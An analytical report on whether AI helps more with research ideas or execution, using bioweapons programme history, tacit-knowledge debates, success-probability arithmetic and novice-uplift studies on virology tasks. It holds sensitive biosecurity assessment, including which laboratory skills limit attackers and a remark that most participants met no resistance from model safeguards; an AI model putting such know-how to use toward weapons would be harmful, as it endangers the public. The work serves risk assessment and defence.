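# Does AI Help More with Ideas or with Execution? Evidence from Misuse Studies, Automated Research and Agent Evaluations

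## What ideation, execution and bottleneck mean

In a research or engineering project, ideation means producing a hypothesis, plan or design that nobody has yet tried. Execution means all the work of turning that idea into a result, whether by hand, in code or through an organisation. AI systems now contribute to both. People often estimate separately how much AI raises the risk of deliberate harm and how much it speeds up science, but both estimates depend on how much AI adds to ideation and to execution.

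The debate about harm mostly concerns biological weapons and people without laboratory training. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, that AI helps such people a good deal if the hard part is finding information. It helps less, at least for now, if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and years of practice, and a model that explains biology well may then add little danger. Similarly, in a research field held back by a lack of good ideas, a model that writes excellent code may barely change the pace of discovery.

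Both arguments are about bottlenecks and uplift. A bottleneck is the step that limits the whole process, so improving the other steps adds little. Uplift is how much better people do with AI than with some comparison resource, usually the internet alone. A model that only repeats what people could find with a search engine in a minute therefore provides almost no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming or impressive.

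### Why two categories are too few

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides biomedical research into nine tasks. They start with reviewing what is known and generating hypotheses, continue through experiment design, ethics approval, the experiment, and data analysis and interpretation, and end with writing the paper and getting it published. Only the experiment is physical, but obtaining a permit and cleaning a data set also help turn a plan into a result, so execution must include more than work at the bench.

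Interpretation is harder to classify as ideation or execution. It comes after the experiment, but it includes deciding whether the idea was good and what to try next, and an unexpected result can send the project back to the hypothesis. This report uses a separate term, research judgement, for choosing which idea to pursue, which experiment to run next and when to trust a result. Researchers also call this taste.

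Judgement is difficult partly because an untried idea offers little evidence of whether it will work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) points out that even experts struggle to rate research ideas in advance, and that carrying out a proposal forces every step to meet practical constraints that a reader can overlook. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that benchmarks of research engineering leave out two real-world bottlenecks in AI research, ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether a change to an algorithm really improved the model. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones observes that computers invert matrices at great speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This division of labour would end if AI systems came to make those choices well.

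The line between ideation and execution also differs by field. A web developer's code is the product, while a chip designer's code, written in a hardware description language, is a plan for a physical object that someone must still lay out, manufacture and test. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who asks an AI assistant to fix a timing problem and within minutes gets plausible code, new tests and an explanation. The code passes the original tests, but it may still have changed how the circuit resets or moved the slowest path to another part of the chip. The role of a written argument also depends on the field. In mathematics a complete proof is a finished result, whereas a biologist with a complete argument that an experiment should work still has to run the experiment.

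Wang proposes counting accepted changes instead of generated ones, and gives a good reason to treat checking as more than a routine final step. An assistant can misread an ambiguous requirement, implement that reading, and then write tests based on the same misreading, so the code passes its tests but is still wrong.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that one person can write down and another can follow. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down, and that people usually gain by practice or by working beside others. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who said that "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins later introduced the standard division of tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins recalls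 that in the early 1970s he was studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and learned only from a referee that Polanyi had a name for what he was describing.

Collins labels the three kinds of tacit knowledge relational, somatic and collective. Biosecurity writers tend to use different labels. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, uses weak, somatic and communal. The first two kinds closely match Collins's, but the third matches less well.

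Weak tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but rarely do. Collins calls it relational because it stays tacit as a result of how people relate to one another, as when a laboratory keeps a secret or an expert does not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders had to learn from one another was of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks science could in principle spell this out too, although reading the explanation would hardly teach anyone to ride.

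Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes it as knowledge that exceeds the sum of what the members know, that no member fully possesses, and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Collins's collective knowledge is a broader notion, rooted in sharing a society. In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. He argues that nobody will make this kind of knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future. A team's routines, however, can consist of weak or somatic knowledge spread over several people, as Jia and colleagues note. Collins's argument therefore doesn't show that AI can never supply what a team knows.

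Weak tacit knowledge is the easiest kind for a language model to pass on, because it can be put into words. Somatic knowledge requires practice, which advice can shorten but not replace. Tacit knowledge also matters outside lab work. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by drawing on collective tacit knowledge, formed in conversation within small expert groups that language models cannot currently reach. If they are right, research judgement depends heavily on tacit knowledge. But their argument is about where human judgement comes from, and a model might make equally good choices in another way.

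How hard a skill is to describe also doesn't reliably show how hard it is to learn. Jia and colleagues estimate that basic manual laboratory techniques take days of supervised practice, while learning to diagnose failures that no documentation covers takes years. Specialists disagree about how much the need for such skills protects against weapons. Jia and colleagues think this barrier is overrated, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks current assessments underrate it.

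### A chain of steps

Bottlenecks can keep a project's odds of success low even when AI perfects one step. Suppose a project needs all five of its steps to work, and each has an independent 60% chance of working. The chance that the whole project succeeds is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. If AI makes one step certain, the chance rises only to 13%, because the other four are still uncertain. If AI instead raises all five steps to 80%, the chance rises to 33%. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models whole economies using the same idea, that a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the product.

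Most of the gap between 13% and 33% comes from the amount of help, since the second case adds 100 percentage points across the steps and the first adds only 40. Spreading those 40 points evenly, so that each step works 68% of the time, gives 14.5%, barely better than perfecting one step. But an assistant that helps with only one of these steps can't raise the project's chance of success above 13%, while one that helps with every step can.

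A chain of equal steps has no bottleneck in the strict sense. In another project, four steps work 90% of the time and the fifth only 10%. Its overall chance of success is 6.6%, close to the first project's, but perfecting the weak step raises it to 66%, while perfecting one of the strong steps raises it only to 7.3%. So two projects can fail about equally often but respond quite differently to the same help. Uplift on part of a task can also be misleading. In the first project, a test of the one improved step would find a gain of 40 percentage points, but the project's overall chance of success would rise by only about five.

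This assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody gets a second try. Independence often fails because the same person attempts every step. If half of all teams succeed at each step 90% of the time and the other half 30%, the average at every step is still 60%. Yet about 30% of the teams finish all five steps, roughly four times what multiplying the averages gives.

AI systems can violate the assumption in the other direction, by failing at execution even when they have the plan and the knowledge. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated execution by giving models both. Each model received a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Qwen3-32B did best among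 the models that answered without first writing out their reasoning, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have stayed above half for about 69 turns. Accuracy fell as the run went on, partly because one mistake made the next more likely: when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy fell further.

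Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. These models are from 2025, so the scores are already out of date, but the arithmetic behind them still holds. If accuracy per step is constant at p, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error is ln(0.5) / ln(p). Raising p from 99% to 99.9% makes little difference on a short test, but it increases that number from about 69 to about 693.

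Retries matter even more. If a person can try each of the five 60% steps twice, each step works with probability 1 − 0.4², or 84%, and the whole project succeeds 42% of the time. Three tries per step raise that to 72%. But a person can repeat a failed step only after noticing that it failed. If the failure shows up only at the end, they have to run the whole project again, and two full runs give just a 15% chance of success. Both plans allow at most ten attempts, so knowing at each stage whether the last step worked raises the chance of success from 15% to 42%. Judging that is research judgement more than execution. With enough tries and good checks, almost any chain eventually succeeds, and the limits become time, money and, for anyone working in secret, the risk of discovery.

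A chain of steps protects against harm only if the attacker has to complete it. Jones observes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to a single link can be very costly. He gives the example of someone using a model with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system. In that case, the defender needs every step to hold.

### Amdahl's law

In research, the question is often how soon a project will finish, more than whether it will. The usual tool for answering it is Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) warned against expecting too much from computers that run many processors in parallel. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary use managed data, and that work seemed to have to happen in sequence. He estimated that even if engineers cut this work by half or a little more, what remained would limit the overall speedup to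 five to seven times.

In modern form, if the work that takes up a share f of the time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. Take a ten-month project that spends 20% of its time on planning. If AI makes planning instantaneous, the project takes eight months, a speed-up of 1.25 times. If AI leaves planning unchanged and makes the other 80% four times faster, the project takes four months (two for planning and two for the rest), a speed-up of 2.5 times.

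The result depends on the 20%. In a project that spends 60% of its time on planning, instant planning makes the whole project 2.5 times faster, while making the remainder four times faster gives only a 1.4-times speedup. Wang uses the same 20% for generating chip designs and calls it an illustration, not an estimate. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to AI-assisted work in general and treats the novel part of a task as the part that adding AI agents cannot speed up. This is a modelling assumption, and the share that cannot be sped up shrinks whenever AI gets better at the work in it.

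Real projects also don't follow a strict sequence. As Wang notes, people can overlap tasks, so a faster stage can help more than the formula implies, or not at all if its output was already waiting for review. Faster ideation can create a new bottleneck. A group that can check ten candidate designs a day can still check only ten when an AI system produces thirty, and if nobody filters the thirty, fewer good designs may get through than before.

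The formula also assumes a fixed project, but people with better tools seldom keep their projects the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law, a counterpoint to Amdahl's, under which users with more computing power take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A laboratory with AI agents might likewise run ten routine studies in the time one used to take, and would then have ten sets of results to judge.

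## Tacit knowledge in past weapons programmes

The claim that execution limits biological harm rests mainly on history. Several states and at least one wealthy cult tried to make biological weapons. Most had money and scientists, and most got far less than they wanted. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that they lacked usable know-how more than materials or information. She and a colleague interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the Soviet and American programmes. Her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* compares those programmes with the smaller efforts of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

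### The Soviet and American programmes

Her main example is an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had to produce. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* reports that the plant received extensive protocols and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon from them. Production took five years. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, skills and surroundings took three years of experiments and tests, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Those three years were probably part of the five, since she attributes the five-year delay to both the gaps in knowledge and the need to adapt the process.

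Even leading specialists needed years to learn weapons work. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet facility that recruited some of the country's best virologists. They spent its first five years learning techniques that civilian laboratories don't use, even with weapons scientists from another institute there to train them. Veterans of the American programme told her that about two decades passed before they felt they knew enough about their agents to use them as weapons. That figure relies on their memory of when they felt ready, so it is weaker evidence than the Stepnogorsk dates. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, also concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough to produce a militarily useful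 weapon.

"Militarily useful" is a demanding standard, though. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), four scholars review Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book and she responds. One reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, complains that she never clearly defines success. He points to the anthrax that leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which he thinks might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. She replies that the leak was an accident with an agent still under development, and that its production process was complete only in the early 1980s, at Stepnogorsk. She counts a weapon as working only if it can cause mass casualties when delivered.

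Her reply is consistent, but it means the Soviet Union had lethal material before Stepnogorsk succeeded. The five years measure how long one plant took to meet a state's requirements, not how long the country took to have something that could kill. Hymans adds that armies need precise targeting, predictable effects and protection for their own troops, and that someone who only wants to kill people needs none of these.

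### Could nuclear weapons design be forgotten?

For their 1995 paper *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories. The designers had learned through years of practice and contact with senior colleagues to judge whether a design would work. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that this judgement would be lost if design work stopped for long enough and nobody trained successors. A later generation would have the documents but would have to reinvent part of the skill. In this limited sense, they argued, the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons, though it could not rule out their return.

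Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea about research from the same period, also based on interviews with American weapons scientists, which found that turning a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist takes five to ten years. Alex Spelling, another reviewer in Eden and colleagues, describes a case in which the United States lost expertise. Specialists retired after the Cold War, and the country then ran into trouble and rising costs when it tried to reproduce a foam material for its Trident warheads, even though the government owned the design and had made the material before.

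This supports the general point that documents alone do not preserve a skill, but it applies only partly to biology. A nuclear programme also has to obtain fissile material, which is a separate and very large obstacle. The designers in these interviews worked on sophisticated weapons, so their training times are little evidence of how much training the crudest working device would require.

### Aum Shinrikyo

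The main evidence about non-state groups comes from the cult Aum Shinrikyo. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that nobody seems to have questioned key members in detail about the biological programme before it.

The cult began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s, had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology, but he lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria, which the programme depended on. The cult made several biological attacks between 1990 and 1993, none of which is known to have harmed anyone.

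Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous agent and would probably have failed at production or delivery if it had, so getting one step right would have changed little. He also thinks bungling contributed as much to the failure as the inherent difficulty of the work. The leaders had short attention spans and gave little thought to technical problems. Animal tests produced no evidence that the first product worked, but the cult went ahead with attacks anyway. That was an error of research judgement, which greater laboratory skill would not have corrected.

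Fear of the police also set back the cult's weapons work. In 1990, after officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Philip Egert, also writing in Eden and colleagues, notes that it lost know-how again when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

The cult did better with chemistry. It made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. CTC Sentinel (2026) calls the result "mass disruption" rather than mass destruction, and treats it as showing the limits of what terrorists can do even with scientists and money. In Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig explains the contrast between the two programmes by saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow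 a recipe.

Both programmes had the same leader, the same source of money and the same need to hide, so secrecy alone can't explain why only one of them killed people. Part of the difference may be that the cult's chemists were better trained for their task than its biologists were for theirs.

Fox News' *Study* reports that Danzig's team found that even seemingly marginal groups can succeed with persistence and luck, because time allows trial and error. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity policy specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours that AI could help today with some of the mistakes on the public record. Given Bleek's diagnosis, advice that fixed a single mistake would have left the cult with all its other problems. A general assistant could have commented on many of them, but the cult would still have had to listen, and it ignored the evidence it already had.

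### The case against "de-skilling"

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2026 article applies this history to AI. She notes that since the 1980s people have predicted that one biological technology after another would cause "de-skilling", meaning that it would remove the need for expertise. Her argument against the de-skilling prediction has four premises.

She starts from the premise that written instructions are incomplete. A protocol leaves out its writers' tacit knowledge and describes their own laboratory. Water, equipment, supplies and skills differ between laboratories, so the reader has to adapt it. Stepnogorsk is good evidence for this premise, because the plant had everything that documents and samples could provide. It is weaker evidence about a patient adviser who, unlike a protocol, can answer questions about the reader's laboratory. The visiting team from the institute could also answer such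 questions, and although its members brought skills they could not put into words, some of what they passed on was presumably ordinary advice.

Her next premise is that novices cannot judge the advice an AI system gives them. She cites recent experiments in which AI-written protocols and troubleshooting advice contained critical errors that a non-expert would miss, and adds that even perfect instructions don't give anyone the skill to carry them out. Experts can get more from the same advice, but they still have to test it in the lab. How much protection novices' poor judgment provides depends on how often models are wrong, and models keep improving. A novice also doesn't have to spot an error in advance if the experiment visibly fails and the model can suggest what to change, though this is harder when a failure looks like a success.

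She also argues that much of the necessary knowledge lies in teams and organisations, including a team's communal knowledge, an organisation's culture and the way it divides its work. A secret programme usually starts with little relevant expertise, and then slows its own learning by restricting which staff can talk to each other.

Finally, turning a biological agent into a weapon requires producing it in quantity and delivering it. Each stage calls for different skills, and a living organism can spoil at any of them. Both the American and the Soviet programmes lost agents at intermediate stages. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore objects to assessments that look only at whether AI helps someone design an agent, since these measure uplift at only one stage.

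Experts can underestimate the later links. She told Hear This Idea that she once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to describe how they would do it, he thought of something else they would need to know at each stage, and by the end he had changed his mind. Veterans of the American programme also changed their minds. Their second answers probably deserve more weight than their first, but they were describing the kind of weapon they used to build, and a less ambitious attacker might skip some of the work.

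### SecureBio's reply

Jia and colleagues, writing for SecureBio in October 2026, accept that some laboratory expertise is very hard to acquire, but they object that the phrase "tacit knowledge" covers everything from using a pipette to solving a problem nobody has seen before. They argue that using one term for all these skills makes them look like a single barrier and exaggerates how high it is. They prefer to rank skills by how long they take to learn.

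| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a whole protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures with documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a protocol to new equipment, scale or local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

The estimates are expert judgements based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists, and nobody has tested them by timing a group of learners. They fit the history fairly well. Adapting a process to a new site took three years at Stepnogorsk. That work belongs in the fourth row, for which Jia and colleagues estimate months to years. Nothing in their ranking contradicts Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of the plant.

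The conflict comes from another claim by Jia and colleagues, that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, some skills do take years to learn, but an attacker doesn't need them, and inexperience is a weak defence. They add that training resources for the basic skills are easy to find, that people can become competent within weeks, and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. Their essay covers the skill barrier itself, and they leave AI's effect on it to a later essay.

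A reader who reports having worked with DNA raises a similar objection to Olvera's essay, which describes biology as an apprenticeship. The reader thinks that Olvera exaggerates how delicate most of the work is, and that basic coordination and first-year university chemistry are enough for much of it. Olvera does not call any of the difficulties permanent, and expects automated laboratories to absorb more of this know-how over time.

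Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the research organisation RAND go further than SecureBio. In a 2025 paper, summarised in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they argue that analysts should stop presuming that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. Their leading example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who had no scientific training but taught himself to build a bomb from online sources, solving unexpected problems along the way. They consider his work more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory. The example shows that a determined person can learn to troubleshoot alone. But it comes from chemistry, and Danzig's contrast between recipes and hands-on feel suggests that chemistry is easier to learn this way than biology.

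### Are state programmes a fair guide to small groups?

States set harder goals than a small group would, and whether a programme counts as a failure depends on how success is defined. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley classes South Africa's programme as a failure, but Hymans points out that it did produce the assassination weapons that were its main assignment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also leaves out the followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh because they never built a mass-casualty weapon, although they made hundreds of people in Oregon ill with salmonella in 1984. Both choices make sense in a book about mass-casualty weapons, but they mean that her cases can't show how hard it is to cause harm on a smaller scale.

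Some of the state programmes' problems came from their size. Stepnogorsk had to learn from a distant institute, a handover that a group working in one place would avoid. But a small group has no institute to send it trainers, and it has fewer people to cover the different kinds of expertise. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, skill with one agent hardly carries over to another, so a group that switches agents starts almost from nothing.

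Aum Shinrikyo is limited evidence about terrorist groups because, as she concedes in her reply in Eden and colleagues, its money and stable surroundings made it work more like a state than most such groups do. Its failure could mean that poorer groups would do worse. It could equally mean, as Olvera's reader suspects, that the cult was exceptionally incompetent and its failure would not be repeated. A single case can't settle this, and neither can the rarity of attempts. Few people want to cause mass death, as Moulange stresses, and those who do may prefer ordinary explosives, as Egert argues.

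### Secrecy, management and skill

Many programmes failed for reasons that had little to do with laboratory skill. Iraq replaced its professional scientists with party loyalists. The director of South Africa's programme used its resources for personal gain. Soviet scientists worked under political interference and strict secrecy, and sometimes falsified results. Alexander Montgomery, another of the reviewers, wonders how the Soviet programme ever produced anything useful, and concludes that its disappointing work with genetic engineering is a poor test of what the technology could do.

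*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that the success of a bioweapons programme depends on intangible factors as well as on information and expertise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees secrecy as one reason programmes lack skill, because it stops people from learning from one another. The American programme suggests that openness would not have been enough. It ended in 1969, before the 1972 treaty banned such weapons and drove later programmes underground, but it still suffered from repeated reorganisations, poor coordination and low priority.

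The historical record strongly supports the claim that organisation matters, and less strongly the claim that a lack of laboratory skill was what held programmes back. This difference matters for AI because one person working with an AI system would have no rival departments and no superior to deceive with false results, and so would avoid some of the failures that ruined state programmes. That person would also have no colleagues to learn from. No past programme worked this way, so we can't tell from history which of these would matter more.

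### Trained biologists and people who learn alone

Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are within reach, noting that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems, and some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

The degrees show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work when they have teachers, equipment and several years, but not how many would manage without a teacher. The competition has the same weakness, since its entrants work in teams and can openly ask for help. The teenagers at home are closer to the case in question, but they are publicised successes, and nobody counts the people who tried and gave up. A laboratory trial with 153 novices in 2025 tested the point more directly.

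The figures do support a different worry, which is that a malicious person may not be a novice. If more than 100,000 people a year graduate in biology in one country, many people already have the basic skills, whether or not beginners can teach themselves. The remaining protection depends on how difficult the harder skills are to acquire and on how few of these people want to do harm.

### Where the two sides disagree

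Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio agree that people can learn simple techniques and that expert judgement takes years to develop. They disagree about which of these an attacker needs, partly because she is considering a weapon that reliably causes mass casualties, while SecureBio is considering the simplest path to a dangerous result. Public evidence can hardly settle whether basic skills are enough for that simplest path, because a convincing demonstration would have to describe the path.

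They also give different but compatible advice on what to do while the question is open. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants evidence of how scientists actually use AI before governments regulate it, and would put more effort into export controls and inspections, which disrupt a programme's learning even when they don't catch anyone. SecureBio warns against counting on inexperience as a defence.

AI help with information and planning could matter a great deal if basic skills are enough, but much less if an attacker needs years of expert judgement. Recognising a failure and adapting a protocol, the skills in the middle of SecureBio's table, are the most open to such help because an adviser can put much of both into words.

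## Tests of AI uplift on written biology tasks

Researchers can measure AI's help with information and planning without a laboratory. In a written uplift study, one group works on biology problems with AI models while another works on the same problems with only the internet. Participants may have to find a fact, choose a method, identify the likely fault in a failed experiment, or write a full protocol or a piece of software. Biologists call these in silico tasks because people do them entirely on a computer or on paper. Participants don't handle samples, so their scores can't show whether they could carry out the protocols they write.

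The tasks in these studies all produce text or code, but they test more than ideation. Some require code that runs, which is a small piece of execution, and others require finding the fault in an experiment, which takes research judgement.

In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND compared teams that planned a hypothetical biological attack with and without a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. That same year, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to biologists with doctorates and to students, and found gains too small to be statistically significant. Models can now reason at length before answering and search the web as they work, and the results of written tests have also changed since those studies.

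### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a later comparison that covers a wider range of tasks and several models. It comes from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight collections. Ten participants, mostly with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models.

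Participants with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The comparison group searched the web with AI summaries turned off. Participants had up to 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question and up to 13 hours for the longest task, a multi-part virology design problem.

The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. This is a large effect, but most answers were wrong even with the models' help.

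The gain varied widely between tasks. On questions about laboratory methods for human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them. On one coding task the scores were 16.7% and 77.8%, and on another both groups scored zero.

Of the eight collections, only the 13-hour task showed no overall uplift. Novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect this meant novices had to read for the information rather than search for it. If so, much of the uplift in the other collections may have come from finding the right source. The task had other problems, including an instruction the researchers accidentally left out, so I consider it weak evidence at most for this explanation.

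The participants' own accounts of how the models helped are inconclusive. Participants most often named explanations and information retrieval as the most useful help, and only 12% named error detection. But an analysis of their written responses found that the models raised the rate of major error correction by 37 percentage points, though with a very wide margin of error, and did not measurably change how often participants did their own research.

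Of the participants with access to models, 89.6% showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. However, many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory methods, so this result is weak evidence of how the same safeguards would handle an openly harmful request.

Four of the collections had scores from experts who worked with the internet but without models, and the novices with models beat them on three. The novices scored 41.3% against the experts' 31.0% on human pathogens, but 25.3% against 32.5% on molecular biology techniques. The novices had the advantage of more time, with up to 90 minutes per question on the multiple-choice sets compared with 15 to 30 for the experts. The scores of novices without models barely changed as they worked, but experts might have made better use of the extra time. The result also doesn't mean that expertise no longer matters, because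 experts can use models too.

### Why the models did better alone

On most of the collections with available data, the best model working alone beat the novices who had models to help them.

| Questions | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogen laboratory methods | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
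| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

Participants would have nearly doubled their scores on the molecular biology questions by copying the strongest model's answers. The comparison is a little unfair because they had no way of knowing which model was strongest, but a gap this wide suggests that they either failed to get good answers from the models or got them and didn't submit them.

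Participants with models could get a question wrong by asking the model a poor question, or by getting a good answer and rejecting it. About 83% of them tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score better. A novice who overrules a more accurate model will usually make the answer worse, even though checking is normally good practice. Participants were limited here by research judgement, in the narrow sense of knowing when to trust a result.

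On a written task, this bottleneck is easy to remove because the person can let the model answer. It therefore offers little lasting protection against misuse, and the measured uplift probably understates what the same models could have given a less sceptical user. Relying on the model alone is harder in a laboratory, where somebody has to handle the samples, notice what happened and describe it to the model accurately.

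Humanity's Last Exam is an apparent exception, but it is weak evidence that human judgement added anything. Novices with models beat the best model alone, but some participants found the exam's questions posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The novices also had up to four hours and a web-searching research tool, whereas the models alone answered without worked examples.

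Participants were also far too confident. Those with access to models averaged about 45% on answers they reported complete confidence in, compared with about 35% for those without. Models brought confidence closer to accuracy, but a person who acted only on answers they felt certain about would still have been wrong more often than right.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

One of the eight collections, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT; Götting et al., 2025), is designed to be closer to laboratory work. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which describe practical problems in virology experiments and leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions require interpreting an image. The leading model of early 2025 outscored 94% of the virologists in the human baseline, who answered questions in their own areas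 of specialisation.

Experts averaged only about 22%, but the scoring is strict enough that an expert can know a good deal and still fail most questions. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. If a question has five statements and a person judges each correctly 74% of the time, independently of the rest, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%.

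Novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio study scored 5.1% on the VCT without models and 27.7% with them, more than a fivefold increase. If each question required judging five independent statements correctly, those scores would correspond to about 55% and 77% accuracy on single statements, where guessing would give 50%. Models took novices from near guessing to slightly better than the experts, but the fivefold increase in score overstates the change in their knowledge.

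Newer models score well above both groups. Anthropic reports 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the first half of 2026, and 48.3% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 58% for Mythos 5.1. Small gaps at this level mean little, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5 swapped places when Anthropic updated its version of the test. Scores have hardly moved since Mythos Preview, and it is unclear whether models have stopped improving at this kind of problem or the test can no longer measure their improvement.

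### Can a written answer test tacit knowledge?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models may be lowering the barrier formed by expertise and "tacit technical knowledge". In one sense a written test can't support that conclusion, because a question with an answer key tests only knowledge that somebody has managed to write down, which is no longer tacit.

The VCT can, however, test knowledge that was tacit until a virologist turned it into a question. Much of what an experienced virologist knows about failed experiments is weak tacit knowledge, which people could write down but rarely do. If a model answers such a question correctly, it has either picked up the point from scattered sources or worked it out from general principles. Experts scored low even with internet access, which suggests that the answers are not easy to look up. The VCT is therefore reasonable evidence that models can supply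 some of the knowledge people would otherwise get from an experienced colleague.

Written tests can't measure somatic knowledge, because a written answer doesn't show whether a person can do the work with their hands. The question writer has also done part of the troubleshooting already, by noticing that something went wrong, deciding which details matter and listing the possible explanations. Even an image question starts from a picture that an expert chose as informative. A novice at the bench has to do all this before they can ask a model anything useful, and may not realise that anything is wrong.

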